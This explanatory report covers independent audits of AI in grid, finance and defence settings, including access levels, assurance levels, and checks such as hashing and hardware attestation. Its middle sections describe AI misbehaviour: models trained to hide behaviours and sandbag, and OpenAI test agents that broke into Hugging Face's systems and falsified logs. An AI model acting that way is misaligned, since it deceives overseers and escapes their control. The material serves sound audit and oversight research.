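# Third-party audits of AI in critical infrastructure and defence: verification methods, access and compliance

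## What is a third-party audit of a deployed AI system?

In a third-party audit, a body independent of both the system's developer and its operator examines the system against stated criteria. Such checks are long established for company accounts and consumer products but new for AI. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 companies in the British market for AI assurance, which provides evidence about whether AI systems are trustworthy. Independent firms made up a fairly small part of that market, and the technical standards they would apply were still being developed. An auditor may therefore have to decide which criteria to use before starting the examination.

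Power grid operators, banks and armed forces usually use an AI model as part of a deployment, which is the model together with the software, data feeds, permissions and people around it in use.

### Who does the checking

The usual terms come from the ISO/IEC standard *Conformity assessment* (2020). An organisation that checks its own product or conduct performs a first-party check, even if it hires a consultant who works under its control. A purchaser or user who checks a supplier performs a second-party check. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no interest as a user in what is being checked.

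Whether a check is first-, second- or third-party depends on what is being examined. A grid company that tests a vendor's model before buying it is doing a second-party check of the vendor's product. If the same company reviews how its own control room uses the model, it is doing a first-party check, however strict the review. A third-party auditor of the whole deployment needs to be independent of both the vendor and the grid company, because either may have something to lose from a bad result.

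ISO/IEC class regulators as second parties because they represent the interests of users and the public. Writers on AI use the terms more loosely. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) count public bodies among the auditors most independent of a developer, and distinguish them from outside firms that the developer selects or pays. The looser usage makes more sense when the concern is conflict of interest. Under it, a regulator that neither built nor runs a system can carry out a third-party audit of it.

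### Audit, evaluation, certification and verification

Under ISO/IEC's definition, an auditor gathers relevant information about something and judges it objectively against requirements set beforehand. Those requirements distinguish an audit from an evaluation, a term Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems and of the organisations operating them. For example, an evaluator might find that a model forecasts electricity demand with an average error of 2 per cent. An auditor would also need grounds for believing that measurement and a requirement to compare it with, such as a maximum error of 3 per cent, and would then record whether the system met the requirement. Stein and colleagues use "audit" more broadly to include exploratory evaluations and monitoring, so work described as an audit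 may not involve comparing a system with a requirement.

Certification is a third party's formal statement that something meets the requirements. When the provider makes the statement about itself, ISO/IEC call it a declaration. A certificate provides assurance, but is not by itself a legal or contractual guarantee. In accreditation, an authoritative body attests that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent and impartial. Accreditation is still limited in AI. The UK government found in 2025 that people could already obtain certificates of competence in AI assurance, but that no organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued them.

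The term "verification" causes the most confusion. ISO/IEC use it for confirming that a claim about past events or existing results is true, and reserve "validation" for judging whether something is plausible for an intended future use. Software engineers use it for analysing whether a program behaves as expected. Arms control negotiators use it in another sense. Mittelsteadt (2021) notes in *AI Verification* that United Nations bodies use the word for collecting and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. It is safer to call this "treaty verification". It checks states, which may try to deceive inspectors. Mittelsteadt assumes that a government with enough will and resources can find a way to cheat, so inspectors aim to catch serious violations in time to respond and to leave potential cheats unsure of escaping notice. An engineer would count a test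 report showing that a program meets its specification as verification, but a negotiator would treat it as one piece of evidence and first ask who wrote it.

### From the model to the deployment

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a part as if it were the whole. A model that did well in the vendor's laboratory can still fail in a control room if it receives poor sensor readings, answers too late to be useful, or raises so many false alarms that they distract the staff. An audit of the model alone could miss all of these problems. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cyber security agencies, describe them in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which they wrote with counterparts from five other countries. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor or control physical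 equipment.

Brundage and colleagues focus on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. They argue that an audit of a company building on such a model is fully credible only if the model has itself been audited, and they also want separate assessments of how these systems act in particular high-risk settings. The case for auditing the model itself is strongest when it is general-purpose, because its possible behaviour is far wider than any one customer can test. Tests at the deployment can cover more of what matters for a narrow model, such as one that only ranks switching plans, but some facts, such as what data went into training, may still be available only from the developer.

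A deployed AI system usually involves several organisations. The developer trains the model. A supplier of operational technology may build it into a product, and some industrial devices now come with AI built in. An integrator connects the model or product to the systems on site. The operator, such as a utility, a bank or a military command, runs the result in its own service, and a regulator sets and enforces rules for that service. According to *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper from the British technology trade association techUK, most infrastructure organisations buy AI rather than build it. techUK urges them to establish who owns AI risk from end to end, and asks government to map where AI is in use and who is responsible for it. Until this is known, an auditor cannot be sure whom to ask. CISA and ASD's ACSC address part of this problem through the purchase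 contract, which they say should require the supplier to state what AI its product contains, where the model runs and how it uses the operator's data.

### An example: a tool that recommends switching actions

A high-voltage grid has many substations, where power lines meet at metal conductors called busbars. Opening or closing a switch between two busbars changes which lines connect to each other, which reroutes the power. Engineers can sometimes relieve an overloaded line this way without paying a power station to change its output, but the number of possible switch combinations makes it hard to choose one. AI4REALNET (2026), a European research project on AI for critical networks, notes that conventional control-room tools support robust decisions based on physics but can be too slow for switching decisions in real time.

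A hypothetical transmission company buys a trained model for this purpose, and an integrator connects it to the control-room software. Every five minutes the tool reads measurements and forecasts, and when it predicts an overload it shows the control-room engineers up to three switching plans. An engineer accepts one plan or none, and sends any commands through the company's existing control system. The company and the vendor state that the tool cannot send commands itself.

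Some real systems are close to the hypothetical case. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues) describes software at TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator, that searches the possible configurations of nine substations the evening before they are needed. It selects about 20 to 30 plans, from which staff choose. The tool relies on optimisation and power-flow calculations, which an auditor could in principle retrace, whereas the hypothetical model learned its behaviour from data. Learned models are also being developed for this work. LF Energy, an open-source foundation, hosts software agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward signal) to support grid operation in real time. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found that 13 transmission operators had tools for optimising switching partly developed and in operation, but judged the technology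 to be at an early stage.

Other tools act automatically instead of only making recommendations. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss transmission operator, describes one that decides how much control energy (reserve power that keeps supply and demand in balance) the grid needs and activates it. Staff check the results regularly but don't approve each action, so an auditor there would examine how staff supervise the tool after it acts.

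### Five claims an auditor may have to check

When the transmission company says its tool is safe to use, it is making at least five claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

One claim concerns which system is running. The vendor may have tested one version of the model and delivered another, or the integrator may have changed an alarm threshold on site. The auditor has to identify the model, the software around it, its settings and the digital map of the grid it relies on. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that depends on them. An accurate inventory can still be incomplete. For example, the demand forecast that feeds the switching tool might come from a second AI model that another department bought years earlier and nobody listed.

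An audit also covers the system's behaviour. The central requirement for the switching tool is that any plan it recommends keeps every line within its limits, both in normal conditions and after the sudden loss of any single line or other element, which grid engineers call the N-1 case. The plan should also be better than doing nothing, and preferably better than what experienced staff would have chosen. TenneT compares its tool's output with plans its engineers already know.

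A tool can have a high overall accuracy even when most of its warnings are false. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell operators to compare false positives with how often the real event occurs. Suppose the tool makes 10,000 predictions, one every five minutes for about five weeks, and a real overload threatens in 10 of them. If the tool catches all 10 and gives a false warning in only 1 per cent of the other cases, it produces about 100 false warnings. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but only one warning in eleven is genuine, and the engineers get roughly three false warnings a day.

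An auditor would want to know what the tool can control as well as how well it behaves. The company says that the tool only recommends actions. The auditor would check whether its output could reach a circuit breaker without an engineer's action, for example through a shared account with permission to issue commands or a maintenance link that the integrator left open. Mittelsteadt proposes a method for checking this in military drones. Inspectors trace where the instructions to a critical subsystem, such as weapons release, can come from. If they can come from a part of the machine that nobody has examined, the inspectors must assume that AI could be giving them. The same method works for breakers and doesn't require the auditor to understand the model's inner workings. However, it cannot show whether the recommendations are good, and an engineer who trusts a bad recommendation will still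 carry it out.

The auditor would also have to examine the people and procedures around the system. An engineer who is supposed to review each plan may have only ninety seconds to do it, with two other alarms to handle and a tool that has been right all month. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the system fails. Logs help, but a year in which engineers accepted every plan could mean that the plans were excellent or that nobody was checking them. The auditor would have to watch shifts, interview staff, find out whether they can still run the grid with the tool switched off, and check what the screen shows them. LF Energy argues that staff need to know why a system recommends something and how confident it is, and without that information they have little basis for approving a plan.

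The last claim is that all this stays true after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues write that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that each finding should state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when those conditions change. Some changes are easy to spot, such as a new model version, but conditions can also change while the software stays the same. In the part of the Dutch grid where TenneT uses its tool, cheap land has drawn a sharp rise in requests to connect solar parks, and staff now face patterns of power flow that they did not see before. A model trained on the older patterns could become less accurate there even if nobody changed it. Certification bodies already keep certificates valid through what ISO/IEC call surveillance, in which they repeat the checks systematically and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the requirements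 are no longer met. It is harder to decide how often to repeat the checks for a system that runs every five minutes, and techUK would like continuous monitoring to replace periodic assessment.

### How these systems differ from consumer AI

A transmission company cannot try out an AI system on a live grid the way a chatbot maker can try a new version on a small share of its users, because a wrong switching action could cut off power to a city. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to begin on separate test infrastructure and to move a system into production only after sufficient testing. The auditor therefore often examines a replica, and has to assess how closely it matches the live system.

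Secrecy is another obstacle to audits. Network diagrams, equipment lists and safety logic remain useful to attackers for years, and a model trained on plant measurements may retain traces of those measurements. Giving an auditor a copy of such material creates another opportunity for theft. The UK government reports that firms already withhold information from assurance providers over commercial confidentiality, and that they may fear weakening their own security by sharing too much. Armed forces are even more reluctant to share information.

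Many industrial sites also rely on old machines that lack standard data formats and computing capacity, so the records an auditor would like to see may never have existed. International technical standards for AI are of limited help because, as CISA and ASD's ACSC observe, they broadly assume an office IT environment. They may contain little about physical safety or about how many milliseconds of delay a controller in a substation can tolerate.

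## What access does an auditor need?

Different organisations hold the evidence for the five claims about the switching tool. The vendor has the model's parameters and training data. The integrator knows how it connected the tool to the control-room software, and the transmission company has the logs, network maps and staff. An auditor has to ask each of them for access, and if any of them refuses, at least one claim will go unchecked.

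### What each kind of access can settle

With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs to the system and sees its outputs. For the switching tool, the auditor loads past and invented grid states into a replica and runs an ordinary power-flow calculation on every plan it returns. The results are direct evidence of behaviour because they show whether each plan keeps the lines within their limits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on access and evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works regardless of the model's internal design and carries less risk than deeper access.

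Black-box tests can easily miss rare failures. Suppose the tool gives dangerous advice in one grid state out of 10,000. It reads a new state every five minutes, so this would happen about ten times a year. An auditor who tests 3,000 random states has a 74 per cent chance of seeing no failure.

Many models calculate a probability for each possible output before producing one. An auditor who can see these probabilities can tell whether a safe plan was much more likely than a dangerous alternative or only slightly more likely. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), evaluators can also use them to estimate performance directly instead of relying on repeated sampling. Control room logs show what the tool recommended during real events, what the engineers did next, and whether errors are becoming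 more common. They cannot show what someone could do by misusing the tool's account.

White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's parameters and computations, including the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. The auditor can use the gradient to search for a combination of meter readings that turns a safe recommendation into a dangerous one, rather than relying on chance to find it. If the auditor can examine the installed copy, white-box access also helps to establish which model the company is running.

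*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about a system's development and deployment, including training and test records. If the switching tool's training data predates the solar parks, the auditor knows which grid states to test hardest and has a reason to doubt that good results will last. However, these records describe the model the vendor built, and the company may be running a different version.

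The auditor also needs access to the deployment's configuration, permissions, network maps and incident records, and needs to interview staff and visit the site. The auditor can then check the tool's routes to the breakers, its installed settings and how the engineers review its plans.

The table uses short names for the five claims: identity (which system is running), behaviour, control (what the system can operate), people (whether staff and procedures work as described) and duration (whether the other four stay true).

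| Access | Can settle | Gives some evidence on | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box queries | Behaviour in the cases tried | Identity, if outputs match those of a known version | Control, people, duration |
| Output probabilities and logs | Behaviour in past events, if the logs are complete | Identity, people, duration | Control |
| White-box access | Identity of the model, if the auditor examines the installed copy | Behaviour in rare and worst cases | Control, people, duration |
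| Training and test records | None of the five alone | Behaviour, duration | Identity, control, people |
| Access to the deployment | Control, people, identity of the software and settings | Duration, if the auditor returns | Behaviour in situations that have not yet occurred |

For the switching tool, access to the deployment lets the auditor check more than any other kind of access, and the transmission company can grant most of it without asking the vendor. The main thing it leaves out is how the tool behaves in new situations, which the auditor has to test on a replica or examine with the vendor's help.

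### Is black-box access enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote in January 2024, outside audits of the leading AI models relied mainly on queries, sometimes with a short published summary of the model. Some companies wanted to keep it that way. Google had told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways than direct access to source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

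Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible inputs, so the results depend on which ones the auditor thinks of. An auditor who can only query a system also can't study its safety filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying fault in place. Asking a language model to explain its answers helps little, because its explanations often don't match how it reached them. They conclude that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny, and that audit reports should state what access the auditors had.

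*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since tested how much the extra access helps. It used 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then trained not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. A run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. Its best result, 58.0 per cent, came from a black-box tool in which a second AI model wrote many varied passages for the target to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered the model's internal computations helped mainly with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions. One such tool, meant to make models more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3 per cent.

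This is weaker evidence against Casper and colleagues than it may seem, because an auditor with white-box access can still use every black-box tool, and even the best tool missed the hidden behaviour in 42 per cent of runs. That tool also requires control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat window doesn't give. But the experiment shows that deeper access doesn't always produce better findings, since the agent sometimes underused a tool or could not separate useful signals from noise.

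*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a team of human auditors could detect sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during a test. An opposing team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. The auditors first had 160 person-hours in which they could query the models and read their internal activity, and they classified one of the five correctly. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full ability of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Measurements of internal activity worked better than queries but raised false alarms.

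In both experiments, researchers had deliberately altered the models. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a paper on evaluating explanations of model behaviour, cautions that results from such models may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. The experiments' results may also have little relevance to the switching tool, because an auditor can calculate whether each of its plans is safe. An auditor would mostly use white-box access to the tool to find the rare grid states in which it fails.

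### How much confidence does an audit justify?

Outside evaluators of leading models still often can only query them and have little time to do so. Charnock and colleagues report that the private evaluator Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. To make differences in access clear, Charnock and colleagues propose three levels, from black-box access with minimal information (AL1) to white-box access with comprehensive information (AL3).

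Brundage and colleagues link access to the confidence that an audit's conclusions deserve. They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI developers.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system and takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of the system, see its output scores, switch its safety filters on and off, and interview key staff. They take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents, but not deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues describe this as black-box access, although Charnock and colleagues would class access to output scores as "grey-box", meaning a limited view of the model's internals. Because these labels vary, an audit report should list exactly what the auditors could see.

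An AAL-2 audit provides moderate assurance and takes months at least. Auditors get grey-box access to the main systems, samples of training and test logs, records of decisions and past incidents, and interviews across several departments. They repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one in service. This justifies confidence that the company did what it said in the areas they sampled, but they could miss problems elsewhere or a sophisticated fraud.

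At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for several years and has white-box access to all models, automated monitoring and authority to examine any system or decision. The company must also account for its use of computing power, which makes a major training run hard to hide. The audit's conclusions are very likely to be true, but Brundage and colleagues accept that a deeply sceptical party would still not rely on them when the stakes are very high.

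AAL-4, very high assurance, is for cases in which the company may be trying hard to cheat. The audit is continuous, and several independently chosen teams make short-notice inspections, test hardware for tampering and use logs that reveal any alteration. An entirely new method of evasion could still succeed. Brundage and colleagues borrow this standard from arms control. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable, expected AAL-2 to become achievable by the middle of the year, and judged AAL-4 infeasible with current methods.

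These levels describe audits of AI companies, so a utility can't adopt them unchanged. But by the same standards, a three-week test of the switching tool on a replica, backed by the vendor's written assurances, would give limited assurance at best, which is not enough to state that the tool has no hidden route to a breaker.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, sets out the terms on which outside researchers examined the incident. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, a research organisation, worked at OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits.

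The original plan was a single two-day visit. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI provided a much larger one for the third visit. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, to analyse the material.

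The investigators could not query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. METR had no direct access to data from OpenAI's infrastructure and had to request each dataset. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of its judgements during drafting and redaction.

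Under the agreed scope, METR did not examine how the agents' behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how far the security breach extended. Some doubts remained even within that scope. More than 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries falsified by agents. Those that METR found were small experiments, but it could not rule out that agents had successfully altered other records. The investigators also had too much text to read themselves, so they relied heavily on an OpenAI model to analyse it. Some of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

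The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation, including into causes in training, could take weeks or months. A grid operator can prepare for one by storing its logs where the AI system cannot change them and making sure somebody keeps a usable copy of the model after an incident.

### Access rights along the supply chain

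METR could negotiate with the company that had trained the model. An auditor of the switching tool would start with the transmission company, which bought its model and can grant only the access its licence allows. That may be limited to running the tool and seeing its recommendations. Only the vendor can provide the training records or let the auditor examine the parameters. If the vendor built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, it may not have the right to give access to that model either.

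The transmission company therefore has to secure access in its contracts, preferably before it buys, while it can still choose another supplier. Its contract with the integrator could include a right to audit and require the integrator to obtain the same right from the vendor, and the vendor to obtain it from its own suppliers. If one contract in the chain lacks the clause, the auditor's access stops there. EU rules already require banks to include audit rights in their contracts for technology services that support critical or important functions.

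Brundage and colleagues say that an access agreement should specify what auditors may examine, how they may use and store it, when access may expand or end, and how the parties will resolve disputes quickly. The switching tool's contract should also specify who may appoint the auditor, because otherwise the vendor could reject anyone it disliked. It should require the vendor to keep old versions available too. Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access to models after they are replaced, so that other evaluators can repeat the tests.

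A utility may not have the bargaining power to get all this. A vendor with hundreds of customers is unlikely to open its training data to each one's auditor. A single audit of the model, with a report that every customer's auditor could read, would cost less, but customers would depend on an audit they had not designed. Governments have more influence as buyers, and Brundage and colleagues want them to require audits in public procurement, with especially strong requirements in fields such as health and defence.

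If the operator uses an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, it can give an auditor white-box access to its copy without the developer's cooperation. It still can't provide the training records.

### Theft, leaked network maps and cost

Developers worry that auditors could steal their models or help someone else do so. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who see output probabilities may be able to work out a model's size and architecture, and that access to its internal computations could help them recover some of its parameters.

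Casper and colleagues reply that auditors don't need to take away a copy of the model. The developer can keep it on its own servers and let auditors run white-box methods through a controlled interface. Auditors can also develop their tests on a mock version, which the developer then replaces with the real model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Casper and colleagues add that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another. This is a good answer for on-site audits but less convincing for remote access, because they concede that researchers have yet to design an interface that is secure, flexible and comprehensive. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a system that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small models outside normal service. Cryptographic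 methods might eventually let auditors check some claims without seeing the secrets.

The auditor should ask for as little of the network map as possible, because it stays useful to attackers for years. To check whether the switching tool can operate a breaker, the auditor needs only the connections between the two, and can study them at the utility's premises without making copies. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, including personnel screening, escorts, accounts that expire automatically and records of every file an auditor opens. The utility can also divide the work so that nobody on the audit team sees both the network map and the details of the model's weaknesses. Some risk remains, particularly if one audit firm serves many utilities and so becomes an attractive target.

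Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the two highest levels several million dollars a year. The company under audit also needs staff to prepare records, supervise visitors and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single liaison officer, which would reduce negotiation but not the expert work.

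A utility can save more by choosing what to examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares audits of models, of the systems around them and of the way companies govern them. Audits of models cost the most and go out of date fastest, while audits of governance cost the least and last longest. The paper is about AI developers' internal auditors, but the same order probably holds for a utility. The transmission company could first pay to examine its own permissions, logs and shifts, and share the cost of examining the model with the vendor's other customers.

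## How can an auditor confirm that the system in use is the one examined?

An audit covers the system the auditor examined. The operator may have installed an update since, or may be running several copies that differ from one another. Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because one of its servers was running the wrong software. Its automated trading used no AI, but the same mistake is possible with any AI system that runs on more than one machine.

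*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) details what the US Securities and Exchange Commission's investigation found. Knight used a program on eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July it began installing new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers. Knight didn't require a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

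On 1 August seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. In 2005 Knight had moved the step that counted the shares already traded, without retesting Power Peg, so the old code kept sending orders after filling the customer's request. It produced over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes. An internal system had sent staff 97 e-mails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under its market access rule.

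Seven of Knight's eight servers had the correct code, so an auditor who examined one at random would have had a seven in eight chance of missing the error. To confirm which system is running, an auditor has to check every copy.

### Hashing the model and its settings

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, called a hash. In Mittelsteadt's example, a common function called SHA-256 reduces the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. The same file always produces the same hash, and even a small change to the file produces a very different one. In practice, nobody can work back from the hash to the file or find a second file with the same hash.

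For the switching tool, the auditor would first list every file that affects its recommendations: the model's parameters, the code that prepares the measurements, the alarm thresholds, the software libraries and the grid map. The auditor would hash each file during the examination and keep the hashes. On a later visit, the auditor would hash the same files on every server, including the standby machines, and compare the new hashes with the originals. The auditor can usually keep these records off site without endangering the operator's secrets. Very small files are an exception, because if a settings file contains a single unknown number, someone with the file's hash could find the number by trying every likely value until one matched.

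The auditor should calculate the hash by running a separate program on the disk or on a copy of it. If the tool's own software supplies the hash, an altered version could return the old value. The auditor should also check when each server last restarted, because a server can hold an old version in memory after someone has replaced the file on disk.

Mittelsteadt suggests fitting a system with a device that periodically hashes the system's code and sends the result to an observer. This would shorten the time a change could go unnoticed. However, the device is still theoretical, and a control room would have to accept another outgoing connection.

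### Signed releases and change records

A matching hash shows that two files are identical, but not who made them. A vendor can show that a release is its own by signing the files' hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the operator can set its servers to reject unsigned files. This makes it much harder for an intruder or a careless contractor to install a different model. However, the vendor can also sign an untested version, so the auditor still has to compare the installed files with those examined.

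Vendors often compress a model to run on cheaper hardware by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The signature may then cover the original model while the operator runs the compressed one. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined whether an outsider could repeat the compression from published records and get an identical file, using 198 of the most downloaded collections of compressed models on Hugging Face. None of the 198 had enough information recorded to do this, although the original model and the other data needed were available for 148.

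A failure to reproduce the file doesn't show that anyone tampered with it. Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four of these collections and succeeded with only one from the published descriptions alone. Seven of the eight matched exactly on one type of processor after they supplied two missing details: a recipe for compressing each part of the model and a setting that controls how the computer rounds its calculations. An auditor can avoid most of this difficulty by testing and hashing the compressed file that the operator will run. The compression records matter when the auditor wants to rely on somebody else's tests of the original model.

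Auditors can use change records to explain the differences that hashing reveals. A useful record includes who changed a file, when and why, who approved the change, and the file's hash before and after. The auditor should check that every changed file has a record and that every approved change was installed on every server it was meant for. A changed file without a record may mean an unauthorised change or poor record-keeping. At Knight, which had no written procedures for installing code in its order router, an approved update was missing from one of eight servers. A daily comparison of the servers' hashes would have revealed the difference.

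### Attestation by protected hardware

Hashing during a visit tells the auditor little about the following week. Some processors can provide evidence remotely, using a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read or alter. The hardware attests to the software in that area by signing a statement about it. In a system designed for auditing AI, the process could work as follows:

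1. When the protected area starts, the hardware hashes the software that it loads. That software then loads the model and its settings and hashes them as well.
2. The auditor sends the server a new random number.
3. The chip signs a report that contains the hashes and the random number.
4. The auditor checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) sets out three checks for that last step. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hashes must match reference values the auditor trusts, and the random number must be the one just sent. Without the random number, the operator could replay a report from a day when the right model was running. The reference values should come from the auditor's own examination. If the vendor supplies them, the auditor learns only that the server is running what the vendor claims.

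The operator never holds the signing key. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes the arrangement in one generation of NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most large AI models). Each chip has an embedded identity key. At startup, the chip creates a second key for signing reports and certifies it with the identity key. The auditor therefore has to trust the manufacturer, and often its online services too. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes one company service that stores the reference values for genuine hardware and software, and another that compares a chip's evidence with them.

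A successful attestation may not cover the AI model. Intel (2026) publishes a sample report for two GPUs that lists checks on their drivers, firmware and certificates, but has no entry for a model. The auditor therefore has to ask which files the signed hashes cover. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the hardware measures the software loaded at launch. If the tool later reads a new threshold from a database, the original report will not show it.

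Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, take the method further by running the audit itself inside a TEE. The auditor loads the tests and the developer loads the model, both encrypted, so neither has to show its material to the other. The hardware signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the tests to the result. When the model is in service, another TEE checks that the model's hash matches the one in the record before answering any requests. After a blackout, a transmission company could use such records to show that the system's recommendations came from the audited model.

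The prototype ran on an ordinary processor and was about a hundred times slower than a GPU. Newer hardware has removed much of that slowdown. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown from NVIDIA's protected mode at under 7 per cent for a language model with 8 billion parameters, and close to zero for one with 70 billion. The switching tool is probably small enough to run on an ordinary processor with a protected mode, but many older machines in substations have no such hardware.

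Researchers have found weaknesses in protected hardware, including one from 2025 cited by Schnabl and colleagues, so the auditor should check that the manufacturer still vouches for the version in use. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running an audit on hardware from several manufacturers so that the parties can choose which attestation to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the tests. A rival state would have more reason than a utility to distrust the manufacturer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on chips for checks between states.

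Attestation could also work as a live control. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues) gives the example of power-grid equipment that accepts commands only from devices that have passed attestation. Similarly, the control-room display could block plans from a switching tool whose hashes had changed. The company would need a fallback for false alarms, because a routine update missing from the reference list would also disable the tool.

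### Re-running logged inputs

The auditor can also test whether the declared model produces the outputs in the operator's log. The auditor picks past cases at random, gives the same inputs to a trusted copy of the model and compares the results with the logged outputs. For each case, the log must contain the complete input, the output, the model version and the settings. If the model makes random choices, the log must also contain the seed, a number that makes those choices repeatable.

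Re-running can reveal faults that hashing misses, because the right model file can give wrong answers if the software around it is faulty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault in Anthropic's service that went undetected for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. It also reports that some companies' hosted versions of the Kimi K2 model matched a reference version only 61 to 72 per cent of the time on a rough measure of how the model used software tools.

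The same AI model may not reproduce its earlier outputs exactly. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits rounds 1,000 + 4 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits but perform a huge number of additions, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the server is handling at once. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large language model received the same input 1,000 times with random choice switched off, and gave 80 different answers.

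Rounding would usually change the switching tool's score for a plan only slightly, but this could reverse the order of two plans that scored 0.83121 and 0.83120. An auditor who compared only the recommended plans would then record a mismatch. The log should therefore include the scores, so that the auditor can see that the difference is trivial.

To set a tolerance, the auditor runs the declared model on every accepted combination of hardware and software, measures how far the results differ, and chooses a limit that honest runs rarely exceed. Karvonen and colleagues set theirs so that about 1 per cent of honest batches would raise a false alarm. They tested three language models, using the same seed for the original run and the check, and more than 98 per cent of tokens (words or parts of words) matched exactly between honest runs. A heavily compressed version of a model also produced many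 of the same tokens, but the differences added up, and about 300 tokens were enough to identify it almost every time.

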